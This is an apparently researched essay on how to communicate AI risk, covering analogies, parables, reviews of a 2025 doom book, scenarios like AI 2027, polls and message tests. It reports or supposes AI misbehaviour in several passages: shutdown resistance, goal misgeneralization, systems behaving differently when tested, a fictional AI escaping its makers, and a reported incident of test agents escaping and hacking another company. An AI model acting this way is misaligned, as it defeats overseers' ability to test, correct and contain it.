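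Evolution is poor evidence for how often training will go wrong, both because of the objection about gradients and because it is a single case. But the basic worry doesn't depend on evolution. Gradient training produced the agent that went to the coin's old location after researchers moved the coin, so such training can produce the wrong goal. The coin experiment also gives the critics some support. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who ran it, found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the failure became much less common if the coin's position varied in even a small share of the training levels. It remains in dispute whether developers of much more capable systems will know which things to vary.

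Evolution is a vivid way to show general readers how the wrong aim could arise, provided they accept human evolution, which a sizeable minority of Americans do not. Machine-learning researchers know how gradient training works, and many have already heard the objections to the evolution analogy, so a writer addressing them would do better to start with the coin example.

### A new species

Comparing AI with a new species explains why a more capable agent might be dangerous without being hostile. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas survive today only if humans allow it. Humans gained that control by being more capable and wanting the same land, without needing to hate gorillas.

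The comparison of AI to a new species appears mostly in talks and books for general audiences, and it is not always a warning. In a largely hopeful TED talk in 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that AI is best understood as something like a new digital species. Species can be companions as well as rivals, so an audience cannot tell from the phrase which to expect.

Specialists object that animals have drives that AI may lack. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that the urge to survive and dominate came from natural selection and does not follow from intelligence. Russell replies that a machine would not need an urge to survive in order to resist being switched off. A machine with the goal of fetching coffee would have a reason to resist, because it could not fetch the coffee once it was off. This reply assumes that the machine pursues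 its goal persistently enough to plan around obstacles, and it is uncertain whether today's systems do.

The analogy can also lead the discussion off topic. Maas notes that comparing AI with animals raises questions about empathy, rights and protection from abuse. Those may be worth discussing, but a speaker who wanted to talk about control could end up discussing whether chatbots suffer. The phrase "more capable than us, and not necessarily on our side" keeps the useful part of the gorilla comparison without suggesting that AI is alive.

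### Grown, not built

García Martínez recommends the line "AI is grown, not built", from the 2024 document *The Compendium*, because parliamentarians can remember and repeat it. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system's abilities come from a training process that finds patterns in huge amounts of data. Looking inside the finished system reveals little about how it works.

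The phrase is meant to replace the common picture of AI as a database or a script, and it is only five words long. Unlike the bridge comparison, it isn't an argument for any particular rule.

The analogy is only half true, though, because engineers do build a great deal. They write the training program, design the network, select the data and decide what to reward. They can also read every number in the finished system, even if they mostly can't tell what the numbers do together. A machine-learning researcher will think of these exceptions immediately.

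The phrase could also make companies seem less responsible, since people don't usually blame a gardener for the shape of a tree. Maas makes a related point about calling AI a "black box", an expression García Martínez uses in the same explanation. That term emphasizes how little anyone understands, but it can hide the human decisions behind a system and make the technology seem impossible to change. A slightly longer sentence avoids both problems: "Companies write the training program, but nobody writes the system that comes out of it."

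### The comparisons people already make

Any new analogy has to compete with those an audience already has. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool and a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), and an assistant and a robot (8% each). Animals and living things such as plants made up 2% each. None of the groups was a weapon or a regulated industry, although few people would mention either when asked how AI works.

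Most of the comparisons made AI sound friendly. Cheng and colleagues used language models to score how warm, competent and human-like each one made AI sound, and every group except "thief" scored as warm on average. Even people who chose a genie or an unexplored realm tended to write about wonder and discovery. Over the study, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%. "Teacher" and "friend" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common.

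People's metaphors also helped predict how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, race, use of AI and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. This is a correlation, and it seems at least as likely that distrust leads people to call AI a thief as that the metaphor causes the distrust.

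These answers are more than two years old, and such comparisons go out of date quickly. Making Science Public (2025) describes a list of AI metaphors from August 2024, most about wonder and usefulness, and reports that the metaphors had changed a year later. Still, some of the public's comparisons are good starting points. One participant compared AI to teaching a dog tricks with rewards, which is closer to how training works than a database is. A writer could add that a dog rewarded for staying off the sofa may learn to stay off it only when somebody is home.

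### What an analogy does to policy

The choice of analogy can decide which law applies. Maas describes lawsuits in which artists argued that AI image generators are sophisticated collage tools containing compressed copies of their work. Others replied that the generators store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The first comparison suggests copyright infringement, while the second suggests that the training was lawful. In the United States, a chatbot that counts as a kind of search engine might share the legal protection that websites have for other people's content. If it counts as the author of its answers, the company behind it may be liable for them.

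It is harder to establish whether a metaphor changes what ordinary people want. The best-known evidence comes from *Metaphors We Think With*, in which Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions contained the same statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others favoured reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of participants said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics.

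In further experiments in the same paper, changing a single word, "beast" or "virus", still produced a gap of 71% to 54%. There was no such difference when participants thought of a synonym for either word and then read a report without the metaphor, so the effect seems to require a comparison and not just the word. When participants chose what to investigate next, the metaphor had an effect if it was in the report's first sentence but not if it was in the last. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the effect appeared even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

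*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments that added a neutral version, "crime is a problem", and found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement whichever version people saw. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth was designed to detect one.

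Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the result depended on how to classify one answer, neighbourhood watch programmes. People had rated these as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. When the programmes were counted as reform, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement. When they were counted as enforcement, the effect ran in the opposite direction, so the result is not strong evidence for either side.

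Their next experiment is more useful because it left out the disputed answer. The 521 participants chose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the "beast" metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the "virus" metaphor, a gap less than half the size of the original. The 2011 paper described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in this experiment the gap between the parties was 22 points and the gap between the metaphors was 8.

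A German replication with 115 participants was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported a successful replication. However, they used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and left out the quarter of participants whose answers mixed enforcement and reform. When they counted mixed answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

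A one-word metaphor probably has a small effect on policy preferences, perhaps a few percentage points, and sometimes none. Describing AI with a word like "species" or "nuclear" is therefore unlikely to win over people who were opposed. Explaining and defending an analogy may do more, because it gives the listener a reason, but the crime experiments did not test that.

### Checking an analogy before using it

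A writer can start by stating the shared feature in one sentence that doesn't mention the comparison, such as "AI companies cannot tell from a system's design whether it is safe". "AI is dangerous, like nuclear weapons" is too vague because it doesn't specify the danger. If the sentence without the comparison is clear and convincing, the analogy may be unnecessary. Maas suggests also asking which other comparisons would bring out the same feature, what the chosen one obscures, and which policies it favours.

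Then say the most important difference aloud, before the listener does. In plain prose, the comparison with medicines might become:

> A new medicine can look safe on paper and still hurt people, so companies have to run trials before they sell it. AI companies can't tell from the design whether a system is safe either. But while a pill works the same way in a trial as at home, some AI systems can tell when they're being tested, so we need better tests as well as a rule that companies must pass them.

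Half the passage is about the difference, which leads to a second request that the analogy alone would have left out. If the argument fails once the difference is stated, the analogy was a bad one, and it is better to discover that while drafting than in front of a committee.

Finally, the analogy should keep the conversation on AI. García Martínez warns that talk can drift into the example's own field, which takes up time in a short meeting. Communicators can test a comparison by trying it on somebody and listening to their first question. If the person asks how long drug approval takes, the communicator can answer in a sentence and return to AI. If everyone asks about drugs, it is better to choose an example that people have fewer opinions about and check again that it shares the relevant feature with AI. Lift inspections would start fewer arguments than drug trials, but engineers understand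 lifts very well, so the comparison would no longer show that AI's safety can't be judged from its design.

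## Literary prose, parables and scenarios

A parable is an analogy with characters and a plot, so it has all the weaknesses of an analogy and a few others. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes one from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everybody. In it, gods compete through the species they created, and the hominid-god says he has nearly won. The other gods are baffled because his apes have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god can't see which part of an ape will produce the rocket fuel needed to reach the moon.

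The point of the redwood-god joke is that nobody could have predicted a moon landing by examining an ape's body, and it may be just as hard to predict what a much smarter AI could do from the equipment it starts with. Readers who laugh at the joke have accepted most of this reasoning before the text mentions AI.

Elevated prose holds attention and helps readers imagine an event that has never happened. It can also convey a danger's moral weight, which a phrase like "severe loss of control" doesn't. But it can make a warning look like fiction, and a story can hide the argument because its author decides what happens. The hominid-god in Yudkowsky and Soares's parable, for example, is right because they wrote him that way. In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review in the *Spectator*, Ball (2025) noticed that in story after story a sceptic scoffs at a wiser, more worried character and then dies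 horribly. Readers who spot the pattern may suspect that the argument is rigged too.

### How stories persuade

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". The usual explanation of why it makes stories persuasive, given in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020), is that people think of counter-arguments when they feel pushed to change their minds, but are less likely to notice the push when absorbed in a story. They also avoid arguing with the plot because it would spoil their enjoyment.

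Stories change people's minds. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 63 randomised comparisons between people who got a film, television or radio story and people who got no message or an unrelated one. The stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, attitudes by 0.28 and behaviour by 0.21. The first figure means that the average person in the story group held the belief more strongly than about 62% of the comparison group. Effects were about as large weeks later as they were immediately, but they were smaller in everyday settings than in laboratory and online studies. An earlier analysis, *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016), found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and belief in its message, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations.

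Stories lose most of their advantage when they are compared with a plain argument instead of no message. This comparison is more useful to writers who will publish a warning in some form anyway. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with equivalent content. The stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for any outcome. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a correlation of only 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. Stories on audio or video had a significant effect, but printed stories did not.

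Beliefs may be the hardest outcome for a story to change. In the 14 studies that Oschatz and Marker analysed, stories changed attitudes and intentions more than other messages did, both immediately and at a later follow-up, but they had no such advantage for beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* reports that stories had more effect on intentions, and statistics on beliefs and attitudes. The two analyses disagree about attitudes, but neither found that stories were better at changing beliefs. A story may therefore be less effective at convincing people that developers can't check an AI system's goals than at getting people who already believe this to act. This conclusion is tentative because most of the research is about health or prejudice. It is also unclear whether stories make an issue more salient, because few of the experiments measured this.

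A parable may be too short to absorb readers. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of research on misinformation, experiments that found no benefit from stories used brief messages such as testimonials, which leave readers little time to get involved. Yudkowsky and Soares make absorption harder by interrupting their parables with asides. One parable begins with a reminder that "nothing like this ever happened, it being just a parable". The *Book Review* in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, calls such asides needlessly self-referential. If absorption stops readers from arguing back, the asides also make the parables less persuasive.

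A story does not seem to fail just because it is fiction, since the 2016 analysis found mixed results on whether that matters. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that a story's main advantage could be that it reaches people whom an argument never would. Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky wrote a 661,619-word Harry Potter fan fiction about scientific reasoning. Astral Codex Ten reports that hundreds of thousands of people read it, and that MIT students working on AI safety still admit in private that it drew them in. These are anecdotes about the readers it won over, and nobody knows how many it put off, but they do suggest that technically minded people have no general objection to learning from fiction.

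### The stories and the title

The plain argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is fairly short. Kraus (2025) summarises it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, written for Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. The book argues that training an AI system to succeed also trains it to want things, and that what it wants will probably differ from what its developers intended. A system far more intelligent than people would then win any conflict with them and have little reason to keep them alive.

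One series of stories in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about Mink, a chatbot whose developers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. In the next, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, as some people prefer sweetener to sugar, so it has no use for humans. In a later version, it prefers strings of nonsense that set off its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does. Each version changes one assumption, so readers can see what follows from it and decide whether to accept it.

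The other story takes up three chapters and follows an AI called Sable from its training to the end of humanity. Sable slips its aims into the version that its makers release to the public, steals cryptocurrency, recruits people who think it is their boyfriend and spreads a virus that causes cancer. Scott Alexander objects on Astral Codex Ten that each twist gives readers another chance to decide the story sounds crazy. The plot also depends on an invented technique that suddenly makes Sable much smarter. Many people who worry about AI expect slower progress, with several competing systems, and Alexander thinks the authors use the invention to assume this view is wrong instead of arguing against it.

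Kraus has a different complaint, that the world around Sable barely reacts to it. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it without question. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a future where AI is as capable as Sable.

The title has a problem of its own. In the text, the authors limit their claim to superintelligence made "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly today's understanding of AI. The title leaves those conditions out. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the book slides between the two versions. Getting from the limited claim to the title takes another step:

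1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in today's world, everyone would die.
2. By the time anyone builds it, researchers may have decades more experience and much more capable AI to help them.
3. Those differences won't change the outcome.
4. So if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

Shlegeris has some sympathy with the first statement and rejects the third, which he says the book hardly discusses. A favourable *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong suggests a smaller change, adding "probably" before "dies". The unqualified title is easier to remember and gets more attention, even if some people would rather not think about death. But a specialist may judge the book by its title, and a writer who chooses a title like this can expect to explain the missing conditions in many interviews.

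### How critics, researchers and policy writers responded

Opinion on the book was unusually divided. Marcus notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* that the physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade, while the *New York Times* likened it to Scientology. Reviews by general critics include Watkins's *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025) in the *New Statesman* and a *Washington Post* review that appears in the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*. The table separates what six reviewers thought of the book's writing from what they thought of its argument.

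| Reviewer | Background | Style | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | General critic | The parables are shallow | The route to a deadly AI is missing |
| Watkins | General critic | The story of Sable is the best part | The real subject is the fear of death |
| Las Vegas Review-Journal | General critic | Too many absurd fables | Frightening but only partly convincing |
| Shlegeris | AI safety researcher | Enjoyable throughout | A very good introduction to an unproven thesis |
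| Transformer | Policy writer | Smug and tiring to read | Intuitive at its core, with too many assumptions |
| Kraus | Policy writer | Vivid and persuasive | Depends on three open questions |

Reviewers' opinions of the prose did not always match their opinions of the argument. Kraus and Shlegeris enjoyed the writing but remained unconvinced, while Transformer's reviewer thought the style was a bigger problem than the content. Andrew Miller, in Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, changed his mind about part of the substance, but not about the prose, after reading about an experiment. In it, AI models that had made positive judgements about 74% of the time did so only 3% of the time when told that such judgements would lead to punishment. Miller took this as a hint that the models were guided by expected consequences.

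Most of the general critics who disliked the style found it condescending. The *Washington Post* reviewer said the parables talk "both down and up to the reader", and Ball compared them to a school play about road safety. On Penguin's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, however, the actor Stephen Fry praises the parables for making a complicated subject clear to general readers.

The policy writers treated style as a sign of competence. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, under treaties that countries would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Transformer's reviewer argues that "fantasy-novel flourishes" make it harder to trust people who ask for so much. The reviewer adds that military force implicitly backs all international agreements, so Yudkowsky and Soares could have said that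 instead of dwelling on air strikes. This worry was reasonable, since Ball devoted a long paragraph to the danger that the plan would start a nuclear war.

Complaints about substance were more consistent. Several reviewers from different backgrounds thought the book didn't explain how today's AI would lead to superintelligence. In her review *More Was Possible*, Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligent AI, points out that the book gives the idea of a sudden leap in ability two sentences in the introduction and doesn't defend it. Without such a leap, she argues, researchers would have many chances to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

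The same dispute continued in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, where somebody posted an analogy from the book's online supplement. In the analogy, you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still stop him. An AI that can't yet take over is in the same position, so testing it is weak evidence of how an AI that can take over would behave. An alignment researcher answered that in practice there would be many generations of Bobs, working first as interns, then as managers, and later as mayors and governors, and that if they had bad intentions, some would slip up along the way. A defender replied that an AI able to take over would be too clever to reveal its plans early.

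The analogy helped both sides pinpoint their disagreement, but it couldn't settle whether failures would show up before the decisive moment. Better prose might have pleased some of the general critics, but Shlegeris and Kraus already liked the prose, and only a better argument could have persuaded them.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller despite many negative reviews, as even Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an attack on the authors, concedes. The publisher's description in Apple Books' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* both named it among the best books of 2025. Sales and best-of-year lists don't show whether readers understood the argument or changed their minds, and professional critics are not typical readers.

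### The Harvard audience

The closest thing to a measurement comes from a talk about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came. Kestin and Soares surveyed them before and after, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on the 89 whose responses could be matched.

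The rise in the median estimate of existential risk, from 50% to 70%, makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people picked the same range both times. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% to 96%.

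The size of the shift depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

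One other person had heard nothing. The groups gave similar estimates beforehand, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved more. They may have had more to learn or fewer counter-arguments ready. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to show that such events make experts less worried. The experts also chose that label themselves, and the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed what people counted as "a little".

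These results don't isolate the effect of the prose. The audience heard a speech and an interview, and didn't need to have read the book. Their answers could reflect the arguments, Soares's manner or the questions from the floor. They might also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the matched group would look more persuaded than the whole audience. The audience was self-selected, and there was no control group. A second group that heard the same case in plainer language would have helped show whether style mattered. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

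### *AI 2027*, Amodei's essays and an encyclical

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, tells a story of AI takeover in a much drier voice. It covers the near future month by month, with forecasts and footnotes, and has two endings for readers to compare. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the aim as hard science fiction in which everything sounds "eerily normal", closer to *The Martian* than to *Star Wars*. The AI goes wrong gradually during internal testing, its makers release it for ordinary commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy because that is profitable. Alexander calls this boring and means it as praise, but he worked on the scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge.

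The dryly written scenario reached at least one very senior policymaker, the American vice-president JD Vance, who said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. His remark doesn't show that the scenario changed his views or that he read it because of its style. Specialists responded much as they would to a technical paper. The pseudonymous critic titotal analysed the forecasting model behind the dates and argued that it had little empirical support. Collier considers the scenario fairly extreme, but notes that it has several competing AIs and gives people plenty of chances to catch them misbehaving.

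Precise dates make a scenario feel real and give critics something to check. *AI 2027* was set somewhat earlier than its writers' own median forecasts, as they said at the time, but people remember the year in the title. A writer who uses a scenario should give the range of likely dates in the opening lines, because many readers will never see a footnote.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes long essays in which the literary elements appear mostly in the titles and openings. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), about the possible benefits of AI, takes its title from a poem by Richard Brautigan, but in it Amodei says he wants to avoid grandiosity and the baggage of science fiction. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), about the risks, opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. The rest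 is mostly a list of dangers and possible defences in expository prose, and the argument doesn't depend on the opening scene.

Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" has spread well beyond his essays. Kraus, for example, uses it to explain what companies are trying to build. It works in policy writing because it is short and describes a capability without telling a story. Many replies to the essays are about Amodei more than his style. His company builds the technology he warns about, so some sceptics see his warnings as marketing, and some safety advocates ask why he doesn't stop building it.

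The messenger matters even more for *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Popes have used encyclicals to address the social effects of technology since at least 1891, when Leo XIII wrote about industrial labour. Readers expect solemn, moral language from a pope, but some find it self-important in a trade book by two AI researchers. Catholics may accept the teaching because of the pope's office, and governments may respond because of the number of Catholics, so a secular writer can learn very little from the letter's reception about whether to sound solemn.

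### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that compares how lay and technical readers respond to literary and plain versions of the same argument about AI risk. Such an experiment would randomly assign readers of each kind to one of the two versions, making four groups. Both versions would have to make the same claims with the same degree of confidence and name the same author. Readers should be free to stop at any point, and a quiz would test whether those who finished had understood the claim or only enjoyed the story.

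Such a study would have to be large. If the literary version had an advantage of 0.13 standard deviations, as stories did in the health research, detecting it reliably would take about 1,000 readers for each version. Testing whether the advantage differed by that much between lay and technical readers would take about 2,000 people in each of the four groups, or 4,000 technical readers in total. A major survey of AI researchers in 2023 had only 2,778 respondents. With 250 people in each group, an experiment could reliably detect a difference nearly three times as large, which should be enough to tell whether parables seriously put off technical readers while winning over lay readers.

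## Addressing the general public

Most Americans already worry about AI. In one national poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In another, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A campaigner who tells people AI is dangerous may therefore only be repeating what they already think, though few of them rank it among the most important issues.

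### Belief and priority

The number of people who seem to fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a mid-September Politico poll in which 2,064 adults were asked how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. For The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), pollsters asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction from AI was likely and which two issues mattered most to them.

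| Answer | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | September 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | September 2026 |
| Extinction from AI is likely | 27% | May to June 2026 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | September 2026 |
| AI is one of my top two issues | 6% | May to June 2026 |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can still be very concerned about it, so the 73% probably includes many people who think extinction is unlikely.

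In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% put AI in their top two issues, but only about 2% did both. The other 25% thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two. About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore gave AI priority, compared with about 5% of everybody else, and rounding alone could account for the difference.

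Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. Another possible reason is that voters could pick only two issues, so choosing AI meant leaving out something like healthcare or the price of food. Some may think extinction is likely but that no politician could prevent it. Others probably answered "likely" without much thought, since a poll answer has no consequences for them.

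Many people who fear AI fear mainly what other people will do with it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. A survey for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order, although most people worried about both. If a writer warns about "dangerous AI" but means loss of control, many readers will probably picture criminals or foreign governments.

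Liberals and conservatives increasingly differ in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. In the Politico poll, 72% of people on the left and 61% of those on the right saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. A message that works on the average American may therefore be working mostly on liberals.

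Support for regulation depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about data centres in their area. It found that 57% preferred a ban to data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to data centres with safety rules. It also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed. The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statement combines two claims and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

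### The Seismic Foundation's message test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a test by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The group wanted to know which warnings might move people to act. It wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, it showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

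This is MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. On an ordinary five-point scale, a worried parent might give top marks to every message about AI, and the researchers would learn nothing about which one to print. MaxDiff forces her to choose. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

If people saw a message 3,540 times and picked it as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 600 times, it would score about +0.17. A score of zero means that people picked the message equally often as most and least compelling.

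The 1,063 people saw messages 63,780 times in all (1,063 × 15 × 4), so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times. With a sample that large, chance would shift a score by only about 0.02 to 0.04 either way, depending on how consistent each person's choices were.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it slightly higher, at fourth.

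The researchers also varied the tactic. Some messages stated a risk, while others appealed to consensus or told a very short story. The theme made more difference than the tactic, which fits Hou and colleagues' finding that substance affected readers more than wording did. Stating the risk worked best for the themes of jobs and children. But each theme had only three messages, so the evidence about any one tactic comes from a few sentences.

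The same shortage of messages weakens the result for existential risk. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which was zero without it. One or two bad sentences about extinction could have lowered the existential risk average in the same way. To be confident that the theme was the problem, researchers would need to test perhaps a dozen messages per theme, by different writers.

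MaxDiff also measures only relative appeal, so some theme has to come last. Respondents who found all 18 messages convincing could produce the same scores as respondents who found none convincing. The ranking also depends on which themes are on the list. Participants in a Clearer Thinking study rated 16 worries about AI, and the highest-rated were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, none of which had a theme on the Seismic list.

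People who pick a message in a survey also may not act on it. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, so a message about jobs could do well in surveys without leading people to call their legislators.

### Why existential risk might have come last

The Seismic researchers offer three reasons why people respond badly to talk of extinction: they avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unrelated to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from studies on other subjects and did not test them. Their own survey provides a partial test, and its results fit some of the reasons badly.

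The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their worldview. People would therefore dismiss a warning about extinction to protect themselves. But then other messages about death should have done badly too. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and the theme of children came second even though focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. In the Oxford experiment on fear and hope, the fearful article raised concern the most. One of the theory's classic experiments also failed to replicate when 21 laboratories repeated it for a project called Many Labs 4.

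Misjudging exponential growth better explains why people find AI scenarios implausibly fast. The AI Policy Institute notes that the length of the tasks AI can complete alone has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Over three and a half years, six doublings would make the tasks 64 times as long. Somebody who expects the gain of the first seven months to repeat each time would predict tasks only seven times as long, and might well laugh at a scenario like *AI 2027*. Why the mistake would affect reactions to a single sentence about extinction is less clear, since the sentence need not mention speed. The mistake is also common among highly educated people, even those who know about it. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a question about doubling to the survey and checking whether the people who get it right prefer the extinction messages.

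The survey only partly supports the idea that people need a personal connection. Adults without children ranked the messages about children second. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Many of the people who chose a message about jobs were therefore probably thinking of other people's jobs.

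*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens when a distant risk becomes personal. Some participants spent a few minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment (1,007 people), the story was about cuts to medical training that had delayed their appointment with a specialist by 14 months. In the other (894 people), it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. Others read an expert's story on the same topic or wrote with the AI about something unrelated.

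Writing the personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with the expert's story, it also raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. The effect on science funding was not statistically significant compared with unrelated writing. The two experiments used different policy questions, which could explain some of the difference. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but they suggest that a writer can make a danger feel personal without changing what readers want done about it.

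Plausibility may explain the Seismic ranking better than any of the three reasons. People know that workers lose their jobs, that children come to harm online and that nuclear weapons exist, but they know AI takeover mainly from films. If implausibility is the obstacle, evidence that something similar has happened should help more than gentler wording or a personal story.

### A real incident

The best evidence for this comes from dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how much they like each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In late July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly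 convincing, but conservatives did not.

Before the August round, details emerged of how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped the test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect, and that people who had dismissed the future risks as scaremongering now took them seriously.

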